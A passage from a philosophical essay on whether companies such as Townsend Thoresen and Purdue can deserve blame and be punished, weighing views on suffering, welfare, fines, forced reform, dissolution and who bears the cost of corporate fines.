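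Townsend Thoresen has a poor case for being excused. Its managers had received reports of ferries sailing with open doors, and a captain had asked for warning lights, but the company kept running its ferries without the lights. That would have been wrong even if every ship had reached port safely.

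## Punishing something that cannot suffer

Even if Townsend Thoresen deserved blame for the way it ran its ferries, it doesn't follow that a court could have punished it. Blame and punishment often occur separately. You can blame a friend for ingratitude, though nobody has the authority to punish it, and a court can fine a driver without anyone thinking worse of them. Likewise, a company might deserve blame even if nothing we could do to it would count as punishment.

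Punishment, on a standard definition, is hard treatment that an appropriate authority imposes on an offender in response to wrongdoing. Coverdale and Wringe, in *Non-Paradigmatic Punishments*, trace this definition to H. L. A. Hart, Stanley Benn and Antony Flew. Some philosophers add that punishment must express censure. Courts have authority over companies, and companies do wrong, so the difficulty is whether any treatment can be hard for something that feels nothing.

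### The argument from suffering

1. To punish an offender is to make it worse off.
2. Only something with welfare can be worse off.
3. A company has no welfare.

So nobody can punish a company.

The argument for blame without welfare also includes the third premise, so anyone who uses companies as the example has to accept it here and can dispute only the other two.

*Corporate Criminals and Punishment Theory* (2016) accepts that companies are group agents that can make moral judgements. It infers that the case for punishing them should include retributivism, the view that wrongdoers should get the punishment they deserve. But it also holds that punishment involves suffering, and concludes that we can harm companies but not punish them.

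Buell (2020) takes a similar position in *Retiring Corporate Retribution*. According to the legal scholar Guha Krishnamurthi, who reviewed the work for Jotwell, Buell thinks companies can be blameworthy and can even deserve punishment. A court can set back a company's interests, but the setback isn't retribution because the company experiences nothing. Buell says the problem is that companies are "too inhuman to feel", rather than too big to jail. A guilty plea may calm an angry public, which can be a good reason to seek one, but it doesn't give the company what it deserves.

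It is strange to say that a company deserves something it could never receive. A murderer who dies before his trial deserves a sentence that nobody can now carry out, but he could have served it if he had lived. Purdue could never have suffered. If it deserves anything, it is more natural to think it deserves a response it can receive, such as public condemnation. Buell could answer that this is no longer retribution, but then the disagreement is about what the word "retribution" means.

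Krishnamurthi raises a related problem about people. Someone who grew up amid extreme poverty or violence may hardly feel even our harshest punishments. If punishment requires suffering, a man who doesn't mind his ten years in prison has not been punished. That seems wrong, because he has lost ten years of freedom. Buell could say that the loss is bad for him whether he minds or not. That is plausible, but it makes punishment depend on welfare rather than suffering, and on some theories welfare doesn't require feeling.

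### Deserving to feel guilty

A more ambitious argument would rule out blame as well as punishment. In *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt*, Carlsson claims that to be blameworthy just is to deserve to feel guilty, and that guilt necessarily hurts. Although Carlsson isn't writing about companies, these claims would imply that a company that can't feel guilt can't deserve to feel it, and so is never blameworthy. Carlsson uses them to explain why people are to blame only for what they control, on the grounds that nobody deserves to suffer for something outside their control.

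Carlsson arrives at this view by rejecting two simpler ones. One is that people are blameworthy if it is correct to resent them. Carlsson objects that this doesn't tell us whether we may express our resentment. Expressing it can hurt, and being right about someone's ill will doesn't by itself entitle us to hurt them.

The other view is that blameworthy people deserve to have others express resentment towards them. But this resentment may not hurt them, or the hurt may be out of proportion to what they did. A bully whose victim protests may feel proud, especially if his friends are impressed. Paul may shrug off fierce criticism for something terrible, while a mild rebuke for something minor crushes John. Guilt avoids both problems because the pain is part of it. Anyone who feels guilty suffers at the thought of their own ill will, which Carlsson thinks is the particular kind of suffering wrongdoers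 deserve.

Portmore argues in *Deserving to Suffer* that wrongdoers deserve to suffer because they owe it to the people they have wronged to hold themselves accountable, show them proper regard, and appreciate the moral significance of what they did. He argues that they can't do all this without feeling guilty.

Carlsson's objections to the simpler views depend on the fact that blame can hurt. As Piovarchy noted, this worry has much less force for companies. (Blaming a company may hurt its staff, but that needs a separate justification whatever the company deserves.) So for companies, we have much less reason to give up the simpler view that something is blameworthy if it is correct to resent it. Carlsson could reply that "blameworthy" should mean the same thing for companies as for people. That is a fair point, but it may equally support the simpler view for both.

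Carlsson also argues that when it is appropriate to resent someone for an act, it is appropriate for that person to feel guilty about it. If Ben appropriately resents John for hitting him, John's guilt would be appropriate too. This argument rests partly on a rule of consistency, which says that if I blame someone for an act, I have to accept that I would be to blame for doing the same thing in the same circumstances. I can follow that rule when I blame a company, because I can feel guilty, but this doesn't show that the company can. To show that, Carlsson would need to assume that anything we can fittingly resent can feel guilt, which defenders of corporate blame deny.

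The claim concerns only blame in the sense of resentment, indignation and guilt, and Carlsson accepts that other accounts, such as Scanlon's, capture important parts of what we call blame. We could therefore still judge a company at fault or stop trusting it. Gunnar Björnsson's *Blame, deserved guilt, and harms to standing* (2022) rejects even this limited claim, arguing that blame doesn't presuppose that its target deserves to feel guilty and doesn't have to aim at suffering.

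### Fines, probation and dissolution

Coverdale and Wringe think that a court can burden a company without making it suffer. A company has interests, mostly financial, which can differ from those of its members, and a court can seriously obstruct the company's pursuit of its own interests. On this view, punishment sets back an offender's aims and powers, whether or not the offender has welfare. This reply fits awkwardly with their recommendation that we judge whether treatment is hard by whether it is *experienced* as burdensome. They would do better to say that losing money or power burdens a company even if nothing feels the loss.

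Setting back a company's aims isn't enough to punish it. A fine takes away something the company would have used, but so does a toll. Suppose one haulage firm pays £10,000 for permission to take a heavy lorry over a bridge, and another is fined £10,000 for crossing without permission. Both firms lose the same amount, but only the second has been punished, because the court condemned what it did.

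Punishment may not require much of a setback either. The fines over flight 447 made almost no difference to Air France or Airbus. If punishment were only a matter of obstructing a company's aims, the court would barely have punished them. Yet both companies planned to appeal, probably because of the conviction rather than the money. The conviction was a public judgement on them and could have further consequences.

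If the point is condemnation, one might ask why the court imposes a fine when the judge could simply condemn the company aloud. One answer is that speaking takes little effort, so a court that convicted a company of manslaughter and did nothing more would seem not to mean it. By that standard, the fines over flight 447 may have been too small.

Buell objects that a company can't understand condemnation, although the people in it can. That depends on what understanding requires. If a company's board accepts the court's reasons and lets them govern its later decisions, the company has taken in the judgement as Pettit thinks groups take in any reason. A court also addresses the victims and the public when it condemns someone.

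Anthony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, has a more demanding theory, in which punishment is meant to bring the offender to repent. Wringe (2012), in *Collective agents and communicative theories of punishment*, argues that this theory doesn't extend to companies or nations, but not because they can't feel remorse. Coverdale and Wringe raise a separate difficulty, that it is hard to think of a political community as a community of equals if companies belong to it. This is a problem for a theory in which the court speaks to the offender as a fellow citizen, but not for the simpler idea that the court condemns a company on the public's behalf.

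A probation order makes an offender meet requirements under supervision. Coverdale and Wringe count probation for people as punishment, since a court orders it in response to a crime, the requirements can be burdensome, and it can express censure. In a 2017 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposed forced reform as the only punishment for companies. Companies may have no minds that can suffer, but they have cultures, procedures and pay schemes that make crime more or less likely, and a court can order them to change these.

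A court might, for instance, have ordered Townsend Thoresen to install warning lights and to send every captain's safety report to the board. It is unclear whether this would have set back the company's aims, since safer ferries might have attracted more passengers. A safety inspector could also give the same order to a company that had done nothing wrong. The court's order would be a punishment because the court imposed it in response to the deaths and made this plain.

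Forced reform would also be sinister if we did it to people. Few of us would want a court to order surgeons to give a thief a more honest character. We can be less squeamish about rewriting a company's rules if we owe the company nothing for its own sake. But if some companies are autonomous in the way that Mogensen's Artemis is, forced reform may be the punishment that wrongs them most, because it replaces their judgement with the court's.

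Forced dissolution looks like the harshest sentence because it ends all of a company's plans at once. But a dissolved company no longer exists, so it can't be worse off afterwards. Death raises the same puzzle, and the usual answer is that death deprives people of the good life they would have had. That answer doesn't work for something without welfare. Someone defending dissolution as a punishment can say only that the company will now never achieve what it was trying to do. Even this may not apply when a company agrees to dissolve as part of a settlement, as Purdue did, because dissolving may then be part of its plan.

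In *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, Fazeli (2026) argues that wrongdoers become less blameworthy as they receive the "moral harm" they deserve, and that this can happen even when they are long dead. If Fazeli is right, wrongdoers can get what they deserve without feeling it, and condemning a dissolved company would not be pointless. But the dead once had lives that could go well or badly, so a critic of corporate punishment can accept the view for them and reject it for Purdue. A court could also dissolve a company for reasons unrelated to punishment, just as a council may demolish a building because it is unsafe.

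### Would another name do?

If punishment requires suffering, we could keep all three sentences and call them something else, such as corporate penalties. Thomas (2019) sorts defences of corporate criminal law into three groups, and defenders in two of them could accept the new name fairly easily. In economic theories, criminal liability is one more way to enforce rules. In political theories, criminal law is a specially moral institution, but applying it to companies doesn't require an account of corporate moral responsibility. Only the third group, theories about whether companies can deserve blame, requires a court's condemnation to be true.

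American prosecutors already seem to work largely in economic terms. According to Jotwell, the Department of Justice first set out its policy on charging companies in a 1999 memorandum that tells prosecutors to weigh costs and benefits but doesn't explicitly tell them to seek retribution.

Coverdale and Wringe warn that whether we classify a measure as punishment affects which legal protections apply. Many legal systems give special protections, such as a high standard of proof, to people who face punishment. Companies may need less protection if a wrongful conviction can't hurt them, but their employees can lose their jobs because of one.

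Renaming the sentences could also be unfair to individuals. The US Supreme Court accepted in 1909 that companies could be criminally responsible. Historians usually say that courts did this to deter crime, but in *How and Why Corporations Became (and Remain) Persons Under the Criminal Law*, Thomas argues that the judges worried more about the unfairness of holding human beings criminally responsible while sparing companies. If a baker and a large bakery chain both knowingly sell poisoned bread, it seems wrong to convict the baker of a crime and merely regulate the chain. This is a good argument for convicting the chain too, but it can't show that the chain's sentence is hard treatment in the same sense as the baker's, since only the baker can go to prison.

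### Following the money

Suppose a court fines a ferry company £100 million. The company finds £70 million by cutting dividends, £20 million by cancelling a pay rise, and £10 million by raising fares.

| Who pays | Total | Number of people | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shareholders** | £70 million | 100,000 | £700 |
| **Staff** | £20 million | 4,000 | £5,000 |
| **Customers** | £10 million | 5 million | £2 |

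In this example the staff lose most on average, though most of them had no say in how the company ran its ships. Individual losses also vary widely around these averages. A founder who owns a tenth of the shares loses £7 million. A manager who ignored the danger and then retired, owning no shares, loses nothing. A shareholder who sold before the news came out also loses nothing, because the loss falls on whoever bought the shares.

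Real fines may be split quite differently among shareholders, staff and customers. A single fine doesn't change which fares and wages earn a company the most money, so a company that has already chosen them has no reason to raise fares or cut wages. If the company has plenty of cash, its shareholders will probably bear nearly all of the fine. Staff and customers are more likely to lose out when the fine leaves the company too short of money to run its ships properly.

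Coverdale and Wringe describe the losses to shareholders and staff as collateral harms of punishment, not as punishment themselves. When a court jails a mother, her child suffers, but the court hasn't punished the child, because it is censuring what the mother did. A court can likewise condemn what a company did without condemning its shareholders or staff. Coverdale and Wringe add that people usually have more choice about joining a company than about which family they belong to.

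This explains whom the court is punishing, but the comparison with the mother is imperfect. Some of the suffering from jailing her is her own, and if she deserves it, that is part of the reason to jail her. If a company has no welfare, all the suffering a fine causes falls on others, so none of it can count as giving the offender its due. The fine must therefore be justified by what it achieves, by deterring other companies or making the condemnation credible. If a probation order would achieve as much and harm the staff less, the court should prefer it.

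Shareholders can fairly bear the cost of a company's fine without deserving punishment, because they take a share of the profits in good years and know that they may lose money in bad ones. This answers, in their case, a critic who argues that if the people who end up paying deserve to pay, the court could punish them directly and leave the company out of it, and that if they don't, the fine is unfair. It is harder to defend the cost to staff, and harder still to defend the cost to passengers on a route with only one ferry.

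A fine still condemns the company for what it did, even if the shareholders accepted the risk of bearing its cost. Their acceptance explains only why they can't complain when the cost reaches them. It doesn't stop the fine from expressing blame or make it just one more business risk, like a storm or a rise in the price of fuel, as the critic may respond, though companies can certainly come to think of fines that way, especially small ones.

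Krishnamurthi suggests another answer to Buell, that the members' experiences count as the company's punishment. If some friends set up a company and commit crimes through it, dissolving it takes away part of their lives, and they may feel ashamed as members of the group. That works for a few friends who planned the crimes together, but at Townsend Thoresen it would mean punishing the captain who had asked for warning lights. It would also make punishment depend on beings that have welfare, so it wouldn't show that we can punish something that has none.

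Writers on legal personality for machines raise the same objection about suffering. They add that a machine may own nothing, which would make even a fine impossible.

### Blaming a group to make it responsible

In *Responsibility Incorporated*, Pettit gives a forward-looking reason for holding groups responsible. Parents often treat a child as answerable before she fully is. They tell her she has let her brother down and ask what she was thinking, partly so that she will learn to ask herself that question. Pettit thinks we can do the same with groups that are only beginning to be agents, such as nations. If outsiders hold a people responsible for what its government does, its members may start to think of themselves as a group that has to answer for its actions, and organise to control those actions.

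A company with no way of discussing moral questions might set one up after a scandal because customers and journalists keep demanding an explanation. The company doesn't have to feel anything for this to happen, although some of its managers probably do have to feel embarrassed.

It is less clear that treating a firm this way amounts to blaming it. If the firm couldn't judge or control what it did at the time, the accusation is false, as it is with a child who couldn't resist a sweet. The firm may deserve blame only for a later offence, committed after it has learned to answer for itself. A regulator who wanted the same result could order the firm to appoint an ethics committee without accusing it of anything.

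Pettit could point out that we are generous to adults as well. We rarely give up on one another's ability to respond to reasons, even after many disappointments, and expecting people to respond to reasons may help them do so. But we think most adults have this ability and often fail to use it. When someone lacks it entirely, we stop expecting anything of them, and we would be pretending if we continued.

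The prospect of improvement is a more useful reason for blaming the many companies that fall between these cases. Suppose a firm can consider complaints about safety but does it slowly and badly. It already has enough judgement and control to deserve some blame, and the fact that blame may give it more is a further reason to express it. To tell whether people are blaming a company or only training it, we can ask what they would do if praise worked better. A trainer would switch to praise, but the families of those who died on the Herald would not, even if they were convinced that it would make ferries safer.
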